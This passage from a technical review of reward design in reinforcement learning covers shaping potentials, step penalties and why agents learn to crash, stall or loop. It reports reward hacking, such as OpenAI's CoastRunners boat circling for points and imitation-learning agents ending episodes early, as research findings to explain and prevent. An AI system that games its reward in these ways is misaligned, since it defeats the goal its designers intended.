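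Müller and Kudenko show that poor starting values can hinder learning even with the best possible potential. In a 25×25 grid with a reward only at the goal, they set the potential Φ to each state's true value, so the best actions give a shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative one. An agent whose Q-values started at +1 had to try every action, often several times, and had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. An agent that started at −1 did just as badly because almost any action it tried first looked better than the untried ones, so it repeated its early mistakes.

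Starting at 0 worked quickly, but performance took longer to settle because untried actions tied with the best ones. A fourth setting avoided the ties. The paper prints it as 0.01, but its argument implies a value slightly below 0, so a minus sign is probably missing.

Choosing starting values precisely is hard with a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead:

shifted Φ = Φ + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

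This adds b to every ordinary reward, which cancels both r and Q₀ in the first three conditions and leaves only the signal from the potential. The test used a grid with γ = 0.95, a limit of 250 steps and a potential based on the distance to the goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, learning from each of three starting values reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching shift.

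The results were less reliable with −1 per step. For Q-values starting at 0, the formula gives b = 1, which cancels the penalty on ordinary moves but lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Ending an episode therefore gives an extra 20, less the usual 1. This total of 19 is the bonus for ending that a penalty of 1 implies at this discount factor, now given all at once. Because Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to 0 at cut-offs, the agent received the same bonus when it ran out of time. In some of their five runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where it had once run out of time. They suggest longer episodes, but Pardo and colleagues' target with the ordinary potential should remove the attraction altogether, since a cut-off would then be treated like any other move.

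They also tried the shift with deep Q-networks, in ten runs per setting at γ = 0.99. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and the potential is higher when the pole tilts less. Shifts of zero or below beat learning without shaping, while all the positive shifts left performance close to zero. This is probably because a positive shift adds a large reward when the episode ends. A shift of +1, for example, gives the agent an extra 100 for letting the pole fall.

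Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 per step for at most 200 steps, and the potential was the car's speed. The agent solved it reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and a shift of 1, which cancels the penalty, worked best. The runs varied little, and none seemed to get stuck being cut off at the step limit, as in the grid.

This is consistent with the results of Sun and colleagues, who improved learning in Mountain Car by making the rewards more negative. Their network had no potential to guide it, so optimism about untried actions was the best help available. When there is a useful potential, the same optimism makes the agent try everything regardless of what the potential favors.

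Shifting the potential can't correct the shaping reward for every small step. With a positive potential and γ below 1, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s) still gives a negative shaping reward. If Φ(s) is 10 and γ is 0.99, the threshold is about 0.1. Negative potentials instead reward small steps backwards. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that each step of progress raises it by more than the last.

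### What the guarantee was worth to a running robot

In robotics, designers mostly ignore potentials and reward desirable postures directly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot whose ten leg joints the agent controlled. The robot had to run and turn at commanded speeds. Its basic rewards covered speed, smooth movement and low effort, with a penalty of 100 for events such as tipping over.

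They added three shaping terms that rewarded an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. The ordinary version rewarded the robot's posture at every step, while the potential-based version rewarded only the change from one step to the next. They tuned each version by hand, trained it ten times and scored every policy on the basic rewards alone.

| | Basic rewards only | Ordinary shaping | Potential-based shaping |
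|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | Middle | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Variance between runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Average body height | Not reported | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly, whereas the gains in grid worlds were large. Without shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping fixed this. The robot trained with ordinary shaping followed the commanded speeds most closely, but it also held its body almost exactly at the target height of 0.60 metres. The one trained with potential-based shaping settled about 4 centimetres higher, which suggests that the target was not the best height for running.

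Potential-based and ordinary shaping differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Potential-based shaping gave much the same results across this range. With large weights on the ordinary terms, the robot maintained its posture at the expense of running. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a runner's body naturally leans and sways.

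Strictly speaking, the theorem did not cover this robot. Jeon and colleagues found that learning became unstable with γ in the shaping formula, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent still discounted its rewards by 0.99. The effect of this change is easy to calculate:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is proper potential-based shaping, and the rest is an ordinary posture reward at 1% of the potential's weight. The tuned weights were 5, 2 and 1 for the ordinary terms and 1 for each potential, so the part that could distort the robot's goal was 100 to 500 times weaker than in the ordinary version. That part stayed small even at ten times the tuned weight, which would explain why the designers had so much more room for error.

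## Agents that stand still, crash or avoid finishing: failures in deep reinforcement learning (2016–2021)

The critical penalty comes from comparing an agent that can reach the goal with one that fails on purpose. An agent early in training can't reach the goal reliably, so trying for it brings less reward on average. The agent may therefore settle on failing, even though reaching the goal would bring more reward once it had the skill. Several well-known failures in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks store the policy or the values, involve behavior that looks like this.

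Failures that look similar can have different causes. An agent that crashes or goes round in circles may have found the behaviour with the highest return, in which case the designer has to change the reward. If reaching the goal has the highest return but the agent never learned this, the designer needs more training or a learner that explores better. The designer can usually tell which is the case by comparing the return of the intended behaviour with the return of what the agent actually does.

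### When trying costs more than it earns

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for each step, with a time limit of 100 steps. A skilled agent reaches the goal on step 50 and gets a total reward of 0.5. The agent can also crash near the start, for a reward of −0.5. If it crashes on the first step, its total reward is −0.51.

Early in training, an agent that heads for the goal reaches it in 5% of episodes, also on step 50, and runs out of time in the rest. Its expected return is 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 1, or about −0.93, which is much worse than the return from crashing immediately.

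| Success rate when trying | Return from trying | Return from crashing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| 20% | −0.70 | −0.51 |
| 33% | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| 60% | −0.10 | −0.51 |
| 100% | +0.50 | −0.51 |

Trying has a higher expected return than crashing only once the agent succeeds in about a third of its attempts. The critical penalty, above which crashing is the better choice, is about 0.031 per step for the expert (three times the actual penalty) and about 0.0057 for the beginner (a little over half the actual penalty).

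A step penalty makes tabular Q-learning optimistic, which gives it some protection against this. Many deep learning algorithms instead adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it scored better than the alternatives. If the beginner crashes with probability q and otherwise tries for the goal, its expected return rises from −0.88 at q = 0.1 to −0.55 at q = 0.9, so every adjustment favours more crashing. But at q = 0.9 the agent practises the route in only one episode out of ten. It learns the task only if its skill reaches 33% before it stops getting enough practice.

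A viral story on the Chinese web about a computer game wolf seems to be a case of this. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, reports that a wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 for running into a rock and 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock. Many readers saw their own burnout in the wolf, and some blamed the designers' choice of rewards.

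The reward function was mostly not at fault. By the critical-penalty formula, catching a single sheep beats hitting the rock unless it takes over 110 seconds longer. But for a wolf that seldom catches anything, 10 seconds of fruitless chasing carry the same penalty as hitting the rock. If a chase lasted 30 seconds on average, the wolf would have to succeed in more than a fifth of its chases to do better than by crashing immediately.

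One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, attributed the behaviour to too little training. With more iterations, the wolf learned to catch the sheep. This is a designer's account of a hobby-sized project, not a controlled experiment, but the later success fits a learner that had settled on a poor strategy too early better than it fits a faulty reward.

### A car that stops pushing

Researchers have measured the same kind of failure in a version of Mountain Car where the agent chooses how hard to push. In the current version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the car starts at rest in the valley. At each step the agent picks a force between −1 and 1, with the sign giving the direction. Reaching the top of the right-hand hill gives a reward of 100, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1 × force². The episode stops after 999 steps.

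This penalty depends on effort, not time. With a fixed penalty per step, a car that never reached the goal would lose the same amount whether or not it moved. Here idling carries no penalty, as in the small grid of Pardo and colleagues, so standing still for a whole episode returns exactly 0. A car that pushes with random forces, all equally likely, loses 0.1 × 1/3 per step on average, or about 33 over 999 steps. To break even with standing still, it would have to reach the goal in between a quarter and a third of its episodes, depending on how early it got there.

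The reward itself favours reaching the goal over standing still. Even a car that pushed at full force throughout and arrived on the last step would return 100 − 99.9 = +0.1, compared with 0 for not moving. Discounting weakens this a little. With γ = 0.99, a full-force success from step 240 onwards is worth less than standing still, but faster successes are still worth more.

The agent can't learn from the reward of 100 until it has reached the goal once. *MountainCarContinuous v0*, a wiki page for OpenAI's earlier version of the task, warns that an agent that misses the target for too long will learn that it is "better not to move", and after that it won't find the target at all.

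Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, measured how often this happens with *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), a widely used algorithm for tasks with continuous actions. DDPG trains two neural networks. The *critic* estimates the Q-value of any action in any state, and the *actor* picks the action. Training shifts the actor's choice toward actions with higher estimated Q-values. DDPG explores by adding random noise to either the chosen actions or the actor network's parameters.

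Before the first success, the critic can learn only that smaller forces bring smaller penalties. Halving the force from 1 to 0.5 cuts the penalty by three quarters, from 0.1 to 0.025 per step. The actor therefore applies less and less force, which makes the car less likely to build up enough momentum to climb the hill.

For comparison, Colas and colleagues used a *goal exploration process* (GEP), a search method that ignores the reward. It first runs a few policies with random parameters. Then it picks arbitrary targets, such as a particular maximum position, and randomly changes whichever earlier policy came closest to each. They ran 1,000 trials of each method and stopped a DDPG trial if it hadn't reached the goal within 50,000 steps.

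| Method | Trials that reached the goal | Average steps to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, noise on actions | 22% | – |
| DDPG, noise on network parameters | 42% | – |
| GEP, simple linear policy | 100% | 3,875 |
| GEP, neural network policy | 100% | 3,773 |

GEP found the goal after about 3,800 steps on average, which is less than four full episodes. It was still running its initial random policies at that point, so it didn't need a clever search. Colas and colleagues conclude that the task is simple for an algorithm that isn't misled by its reward. The size of the policy network made no real difference.

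The two methods also explore differently, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reward. A random policy reacts to position and speed in the same way for a whole episode, which might rock the car more effectively than adding noise to the actor's choices, even without a misleading reward. Running DDPG with noise but without learning would have separated the effect of the reward from that of exploration.

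Other results do support their explanation. Noise that started strong and faded during training worked significantly better than constant noise, as expected if an early success is what matters. Colas and colleagues also tested Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for its speed at every step. This reward gives useful information from the start, and the ranking reversed. The best policies found by GEP alone averaged about 2,100, compared with about 5,400 for those found by DDPG with parameter noise.

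In Mountain Car, the best policy is also close to failure, because the ideal car pushes only just hard enough to get over the hill. An agent that has learned the task and keeps reducing its effort can suddenly lose the whole 100-point reward. A gradient-based algorithm can't detect this drop until the car has stopped reaching the goal.

The obvious remedy is to show DDPG some successes. GEP-PG, the combined method named in the paper's title, does this by loading the recordings from a GEP search into DDPG's memory before training starts. On Half-Cheetah it beat both GEP and DDPG. On Mountain Car it was only slightly better than DDPG and worse than GEP alone, even though GEP's recordings meant that it didn't have to find the first success itself.

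### Finding the reward and still ignoring it

Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, show how a learner can have successes in its memory and fail to use them. In their very easy task, the agent starts at the left end of a line and can move up to 0.1 in either direction per step. Stepping any distance off the left end earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There are no other rewards or penalties, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

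DDPG with its usual noise learned this task in only 94% of runs. Matheron and colleagues suspected poor exploration, so they replaced the noise with a rule that took a random action one time in ten. This gave the agent at least a 5% chance of succeeding on the first step of any episode. About 1% of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 steps, and every failed agent they looked at went right at full speed from every position, even though rewarded moves to the left were regularly added to its memory.

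Success depended on how soon the agent first found the reward. It learned the task in every run where it found the reward within its first 50 steps, which was 63% of runs. It learned in 96% of the runs where the first reward came later, and in 87% of those where it had not come within 1,600 steps.

The failure begins before there is any reward to learn from. The actor and critic networks start with small random errors, and the actor follows the slopes in the critic's errors until it is moving at full speed in one direction, which is to the right half the time.

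What happens next depends on how DDPG updates the critic. With continuous actions there are too many Q-values to pick out the highest one, as Q-learning does, so DDPG uses the value of the action that the *actor* would take next:

target = reward + γ × (value of the actor's own action in the next state).

If the actor always goes right, whatever follows the current move is worth 0. The critic then correctly learns that a move is worth 1 if it steps off the left end immediately and 0 otherwise. Plotted against the action, this value is a single step, flat on both sides. The actor's action, +0.1, lies far out on the flat part, where the slope is zero, so the actor doesn't change. As long as it doesn't, the critic's values remain correct, so the critic doesn't change either.

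More data doesn't help stuck runs, even when the data is good. Matheron and colleagues let some runs train for 20,000 steps and then collected all further experience with the best possible policy, but the stuck runs did not recover. Changing how the actor was updated did help. When the algorithm sampled 100 actions, picked the one with the highest Q-value and moved the actor towards it, the success rate quickly reached 100%. *Soft actor-critic*, whose policy is random by design, also solved the task immediately.

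In theory every actor that drifts to the right should get stuck, which would be half of them. Only 1% do, because a neural network can't represent a sharp step and usually smooths it into a slope that leads the actor back. This makes it hard to know how much the problem matters in larger tasks. In versions of two standard robot simulations with sparse rewards, the sampling method beat ordinary DDPG, but Matheron and colleagues acknowledge that other weaknesses of DDPG could have contributed.

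The task's only reward is in the right place, so the failure is entirely due to the learner. The task also has no penalties, which shows that an agent can ignore a goal even when nothing deters it. A constant step penalty would not have freed the stuck agents. Every move that stays on the line would still lead to the same walk to the right and the same total penalty, so the critic's values would be lower but just as flat around the actor's choice. The penalty in Mountain Car does produce a slope, but before the first success that slope leads to zero force.

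Matheron and colleagues didn't test Mountain Car, and its penalty on effort changes the shape of the value function the critic learns. Their explanation may therefore not account for GEP-PG's weak result there, even though the memory also contained successes that helped DDPG little.

### A boat that never finishes

Better exploration would not have prevented the best-known failure of the period. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing.

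The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The agent earned more reward than the human players did, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the learner. A more capable learner would have found the lagoon sooner or circled it more efficiently, and only a different reward could have got the boat to the finish. In the Mountain Car task, the reward was sound and the fault lay in the learner, since a search that ignored the reward did better.

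DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as shaping rewards that changed the best policy because they were not potential-based. The same fault made the bicycle circle its starting point. However, "shaping" is a slightly loose term here because, by OpenAI's account, the score contained no separate reward for progress round the course for the targets to supplement.

A step penalty could also have prevented this failure. If each target is worth v points and a lap takes k steps, circling earns 3v/k per step. A penalty above that would make every lap lose points, giving the agent a reason to reach the finish if finishing ended the episode. A smaller penalty would only lower the score for circling.

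Clark and Amodei suggest other remedies, including human ratings of whole episodes and transfer from similar games, where the aim is usually to finish. They also suggest having the agent imitate people, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to complete the course. Imitation removes the need to write a reward by hand, but one popular form builds its own reward, which can also make an agent go in circles.

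### Rewards learned from demonstrations

In *adversarial imitation learning*, the designer supplies recordings of an expert instead of a reward. A neural network called the *discriminator* learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's. For each move, it outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the move is the expert's. The agent receives a higher reward when D is higher, and the discriminator and the agent's network keep training against each other.

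In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out that the formula for turning D into a reward has side effects. They examine three common formulas. The first two appear in versions of *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), and the third comes from a related method, AIRL.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
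| 0.5 | +0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +2.30 | −0.11 | +2.20 |

All three rise with D, so each gives the more expert-like of two moves a higher reward. But they differ in sign, and the sign affects whether the agent benefits from a longer or shorter episode, whatever the expert demonstrated. If every move earns a positive reward, the agent benefits from prolonging the episode, as in the 4×3 grid world with a positive reward per step. If every move earns a negative reward, the formula acts as a step penalty, and the agent benefits from ending the episode in any way it can.

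A penalty of c per step acts like a bonus of γc/(1 − γ) for ending the episode. Suppose the discriminator can't distinguish the agent's moves from the expert's and outputs D = 0.5 for every move. With γ = 0.99, the reward log D is then a penalty of 0.69 per step, which acts like a bonus of about 69 for ending the episode. The reward −log(1 − D) is instead +0.69 per step, which acts like a penalty of about 69 for ending it.

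The third formula can give rewards of either sign, but nearly all of them are negative at the start of training, when the agent moves so clumsily that the discriminator easily recognises it. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents often learn to finish early at this stage instead of imitating the expert. The fault lies in the reward, which at this point ranks a quick end above a long, clumsy attempt at imitation.

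They illustrate the opposite bias with three states, numbered 1, 2 and the goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The expert never moves back, so a well-trained discriminator gives that move D = 0 and the agent earns nothing for it. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3.

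With −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0, 0.69 and 1.10. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the last two, which are base-10 logarithms, but the argument depends only on their ratio.) At γ = 0.99 the returns are

expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

route with a loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44.

The agent scores higher by doing something the expert never did. The direct route would score higher only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than (1 − γ²)/γ, or about 2%, of the reward for the last move, but it is 63%.

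Training the discriminator further hardly helps. If the agent loops k times before finishing, the move from 1 to 2 still makes up half of its moves and earns 0.69. The reward for the last move rises as that move becomes rarer, but only to log(k + 2). The agent would have to loop about 10¹⁵ times before another loop stopped increasing its return.

Kostrikov and colleagues then tested how much of GAIL's apparent success comes from the sign of its reward alone. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose own reward includes a bonus for every step it survives. They replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave 0.5 for every move, so the agent earned the same positive reward on each step and had no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to copy the expert's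 recorded actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from the demonstrations.

The same always-positive reward did badly where speed mattered. In two further tasks, a simulated robot arm had to touch a given block as quickly as possible, or push one block against another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations, but the agent trained with this reward completely failed to reproduce them.

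Choosing the formula whose sign suits the task would avoid both failures, but then the designer has to know in advance whether the task rewards speed or survival, which is part of what the demonstrations were meant to convey. Kostrikov and colleagues instead change what happens after the end. They treat a finished episode as if the agent had moved into an *absorbing state*, one that it can never leave. Other methods give this state a reward of 0, usually without mentioning it. Their version shows the state to the discriminator, in the expert's recordings as well as the agent's, and lets the agent keep earning whatever reward the discriminator assigns to it. If that reward is rₐ, the return from the last move onwards becomes

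(reward for the last move) + γrₐ/(1 − γ).

The second term can cancel the unwanted bonus for ending. With the untrained discriminator and log D as the reward, every step gives −0.69, both before and after the episode ends, so every policy returns about −69 whether the agent finishes early or late. Once the discriminator has learned something, the term depends on how the expert behaves. The absorbing state earns a high reward if the expert finishes quickly, because it then appears often in the expert's recordings, and a low reward if the expert keeps hopping and never falls, because it then appears only in the agent's recordings.

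Adding the formula's second term directly to the last reward made learning much less stable, so Kostrikov and colleagues instead added moves from the absorbing state to itself to the agent's memory and let the critic learn their value. The robot arm then quickly learned both tasks from the same human demonstrations. Their full algorithm, as listed, also uses the third reward formula, so the absorbing state may not be the only reason the arm improved. That formula also needed the correction. In separate tests, they compared it with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state, which was meant to keep agents from ending their episodes early.

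The correction removes the bias towards long or short episodes, but it treats all endings alike. Kostrikov and colleagues mark the absorbing state with a single indicator and set everything else in its description to zero, so it looks the same whether the agent reached the goal or fell over. In a task with both kinds of ending, a quick crash would be followed by the same stream of rewards as a success, and only the rewards for the moves leading up to the crash could make it score lower.

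## Setting the size of the penalty: design methods and their tests (2009–2024)

The absorbing state of Kostrikov and colleagues corrects a reward that a network has learned from demonstrations. A designer who writes the reward by hand has to choose its numbers, including the size of the step penalty. Since 2009, researchers have studied how to choose these numbers and how often experienced designers get them wrong.

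### Different rewards for limited agents

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) question whether an agent should be trained on exactly what its designer cares about. They distinguish between the reward that the agent learns from and *fitness*, the designer's own score for the agent's whole life. A reward is *optimal* for a particular agent if learning from it leads to the highest expected fitness across the environments the agent might face. The reward is then a setting of the agent, like its learning rate, and need not resemble the fitness.

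They tested the idea on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent isn't thirsty. It stops hunger for one step. Drinking stops thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step. Fitness is the number of steps without hunger, so water has no value in itself. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst, over lives of 75,000 steps. This one did best:

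| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so in practice this reward is a small step penalty that becomes five times larger when the agent is thirsty. A reward that was positive on steps without hunger and 0 on all others did very poorly. Singh and colleagues' explanation, which matches Koenig and Simmons', is that Q-values that start close to 0 are optimistic only if the agent can receive penalties.

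Fitness depended heavily on the size of the thirst penalty. It peaked when a hungry agent's reward was 0.04 lower if it was also thirsty. Under some of the other rewards, the agent was free of thirst far more often but ate less.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that the agents that benefit from a reward different from the designer's goal are those with some limitation, such as a short planning horizon. In one test, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Each time it eats, a new worm appears in a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and the bird plans a fixed number of moves ahead.

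Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions that the bird had not recently taken in its current square. The reward made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan, or to one that could plan 8 moves ahead, which is enough to reach the worm from anywhere. It greatly helped birds that planned fewer than 8 moves ahead, in some cases as much as planning two more moves ahead did.

In a second test, the bird could plan ahead without limit but saw the worm only when standing on it. With a reward only for eating, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, while a bird that moved at random ate 0.0060. With the best mixture of rewards for eating and for neglected actions, it ate 0.0745, compared with 0.1153 for an ideal bird that remembered where it had already looked. That mixture gave the reward for neglected actions almost seven times the weight of the reward for eating.

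Sorg and colleagues found these rewards by simulating many candidates beforehand. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that instead adjusts the reward while the agent is running.

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should express what the agent should achieve, not how, and that hints about good behaviour belong in the starting policy or starting values. This advice seems to rule out reward shaping. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that Sutton and Barto break their own rule when they encourage one of their agents to explore by adding a bonus that grows with the time since it last tried a move.

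The advice is compatible with Singh and colleagues' theory if the designer uses one set of rewards to judge the agent and another to train it. A step penalty can belong to either set. If each step a delivery robot takes uses electricity, the penalty is part of the task and should match the price of that electricity. If the penalty only serves to make the agent explore, the designer can use whatever size trains the best agent, but should then judge that agent by its success rate and speed instead of its return.

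### Rewards that are easy to learn from

Reward functions with the same best policy can differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured this on Russell and Norvig's 4×3 grid. They chose a target policy and drew about 10 million random reward functions, each assigning every square a number between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000 of these made the target policy the best one, and Q-learning's progress varied widely among them.

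The rewards that led to faster learning shared two properties. The first is that the agent doesn't have to look far ahead. This is measured by the *subjective discount*, the lowest the discount factor can go, starting from its real value, before the target policy stops being best. At a factor of 0.55, a reward five steps away counts for only 5% of its value, so if the target policy is still best there, the agent can choose well by looking a few steps ahead. The second is a large *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the second best. If the gap is large, small errors in the Q-values don't change the agent's choice.

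The random search reached subjective discounts of about 0.55. To do better, Sowerby and colleagues used *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the best numbers under a set of linear conditions. It applies here because the value of a fixed policy varies linearly with the rewards, as in the exercise on the grid's thresholds. In every state they require

value of the target action ≥ value of any other action + δ,

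both at the real discount factor and at a lower one. The program then finds rewards between −1 and 1 that make δ as large as possible. This brought the subjective discount down to almost zero.

| | Step | Goal | Lava | Correct actions in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook rewards | −0.04 | +1 | −1 | 83,666 |
| Rewards from the linear program | −0.0223 | +0.6119 | −1 | 88,364 |

An action counts as correct if it has the highest Q-value and matches the target policy, and the figures are averages over 100 runs. The new rewards cut the number of mistakes by 29%. Their step penalty is smaller even as a share of the difference between the two exit rewards (1.4% instead of 2%), so a larger penalty doesn't always mean faster learning. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Sowerby and colleagues use, both penalties are also below about 0.05, the level at which walking into the lava could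 become better than wandering forever.

A low subjective discount wasn't everything. When they compared rewards built for different values of it, the agent learned fastest at an intermediate one.

Sowerby and colleagues draw three pieces of advice from a second test, on a row of 60 states with the goal at the far end. The first is to penalise steps. The smallest action gap was 0.0024 with a reward only at the goal, 0.0485 with −1 per step, and 0.0509 with both. The last figure is the sum of the other two, so the step penalty accounts for nearly all of it. Learning was much faster with either of the rewards that included a penalty than with the goal reward alone.

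They next advise making subgoal rewards increase towards the goal. They placed a subgoal at every third state and gave −1 in the other states before the goal. With −0.7 at every subgoal, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals, but rewards that rose along the row sped up learning. They also recommend giving every state its own reward, but only if the rewards are carefully designed. The best design kept all the intermediate rewards negative, so the agent had no reason to stay in those states, while a carelessly chosen one did much worse.

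*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly a positive reward per step can fail. In the paper's small Pac-Man game, the agent gets 10 for eating all the food and −10 if the ghost catches it.

| Extra rewards | Wins after 1,000 episodes | Wins after 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| +1 per food pellet | 78.0% | 98.4% |
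| +1 per pellet and +1 per step survived | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the pellets is safe because the agent can eat each one only once. The survival reward is a step penalty with the wrong sign, and with it the agent dodged the ghost instead of eating. Zhai and colleagues also prove that rewards for one-time subgoals reduce the computation needed to find a route to the goal. But when there are several routes, the agent may settle on one that isn't the shortest.

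Linear programming is mainly a way to study rewards, because it requires the target policy and the probabilities of where each action leads.

### Robots that learned from −1 per step

Vasan and colleagues instead removed every reward term except the step penalty. They compared three versions of Reacher, a task in which a simulated two-joint arm must move its fingertip to a target and keep it there.

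| Version | Reward on each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target almost at rest |

They trained soft actor-critic 30 times on each version, with an easy (large) and a hard (small) target. The arm learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time one, whose learning curves also varied more. But the final minimum-time policies reached the easy target about three times as fast as the others and the hard one about twice as fast, and they stayed inside it longer. On the hard target, they also scored higher on the guiding reward than the policies trained with it.

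Only the minimum-time version required the arm to slow down before the episode could end, which may explain part of its advantage in staying on the target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the −1 penalty. It is still good evidence that the reward giving the fastest early progress may not give the best final policy.

The arm can learn from the −1 penalty where the target is only if it sometimes reaches the target by chance, and the time limit affects how often that happens. A longer limit gives each attempt more time, but the arm can spend that time stuck in an unhelpful position. When time runs out, Vasan and colleagues move the arm to a new starting position, leave the target where it is and keep counting penalties, including one for the reset. Because the episode continues, they can change the time limit without changing the task, so they recommend tuning it like any other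 training setting.

They recommend choosing a limit at which the untrained policy reaches the goal at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. At that rate, the learner's memory of 100,000 steps contains about 50 successes. Each update uses 256 steps from the memory, so roughly one update in eight includes a success. They applied this guideline to four real robots that learned from camera images, with five training runs each.

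| Robot and task | Time limit (steps) | Goal hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Hours of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: bring its camera close to a bean bag | 75 | 12.6 | 60,000 | 0.7 |
| Same | 150 | 13.0 | | |
| Same | 750 | 7.8 | | |
| UR5 arm: move to a red target on a screen | 150 | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Create, a mobile robot: reach a green sticky note | 333 | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.3 |
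| Vector, a small mobile robot: find its charger | 300 | 11 | 160,000 | 4.4 |

(The paper gives 1.1 hours for the Franka arm, but 60,000 steps at 25 per second take 40 minutes.) All four robots learned their tasks. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than policies trained with a guiding reward, a much smaller gain than in simulation.

None of these tasks has a cheap failure ending, so a step penalty of any size is safe. If the arm could also end the episode by triggering an emergency stop, the formula for the critical penalty with c = 1 and G = 0 would require

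L > T − k,

so that the stop costs more than the steps it saves. For an arm that needs 150 steps to reach the target and 10 to trigger the stop, L has to be more than 140. A beginner that needs 1,000 steps would require an L of more than 990. A simpler solution is to treat the emergency stop as Vasan and colleagues treat running out of time, with a charge for the reset and the same target afterwards. The stop then no longer ends the penalties.

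### Checking what a reward favours

A designer can find many faults in a reward function without training an agent, by calculating the returns of a few outcomes and comparing them with what people want. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving, examined ten of them closely and were able to calculate returns for nine. They compared an imagined car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

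Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash and still score as well as a parked one. In the toy driving task, with returns of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, it could crash once for every five safe trips. If each trip is 10 kilometres and the crash happens halfway through a sixth, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States would. One of the nine papers concerned a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

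A step penalty makes this test harder to pass, because a parked car incurs it until time runs out. With a limit of H steps, staying put returns −cH and crashing on step k returns −L − ck. Crashing scores higher once

c > L/(H − k).

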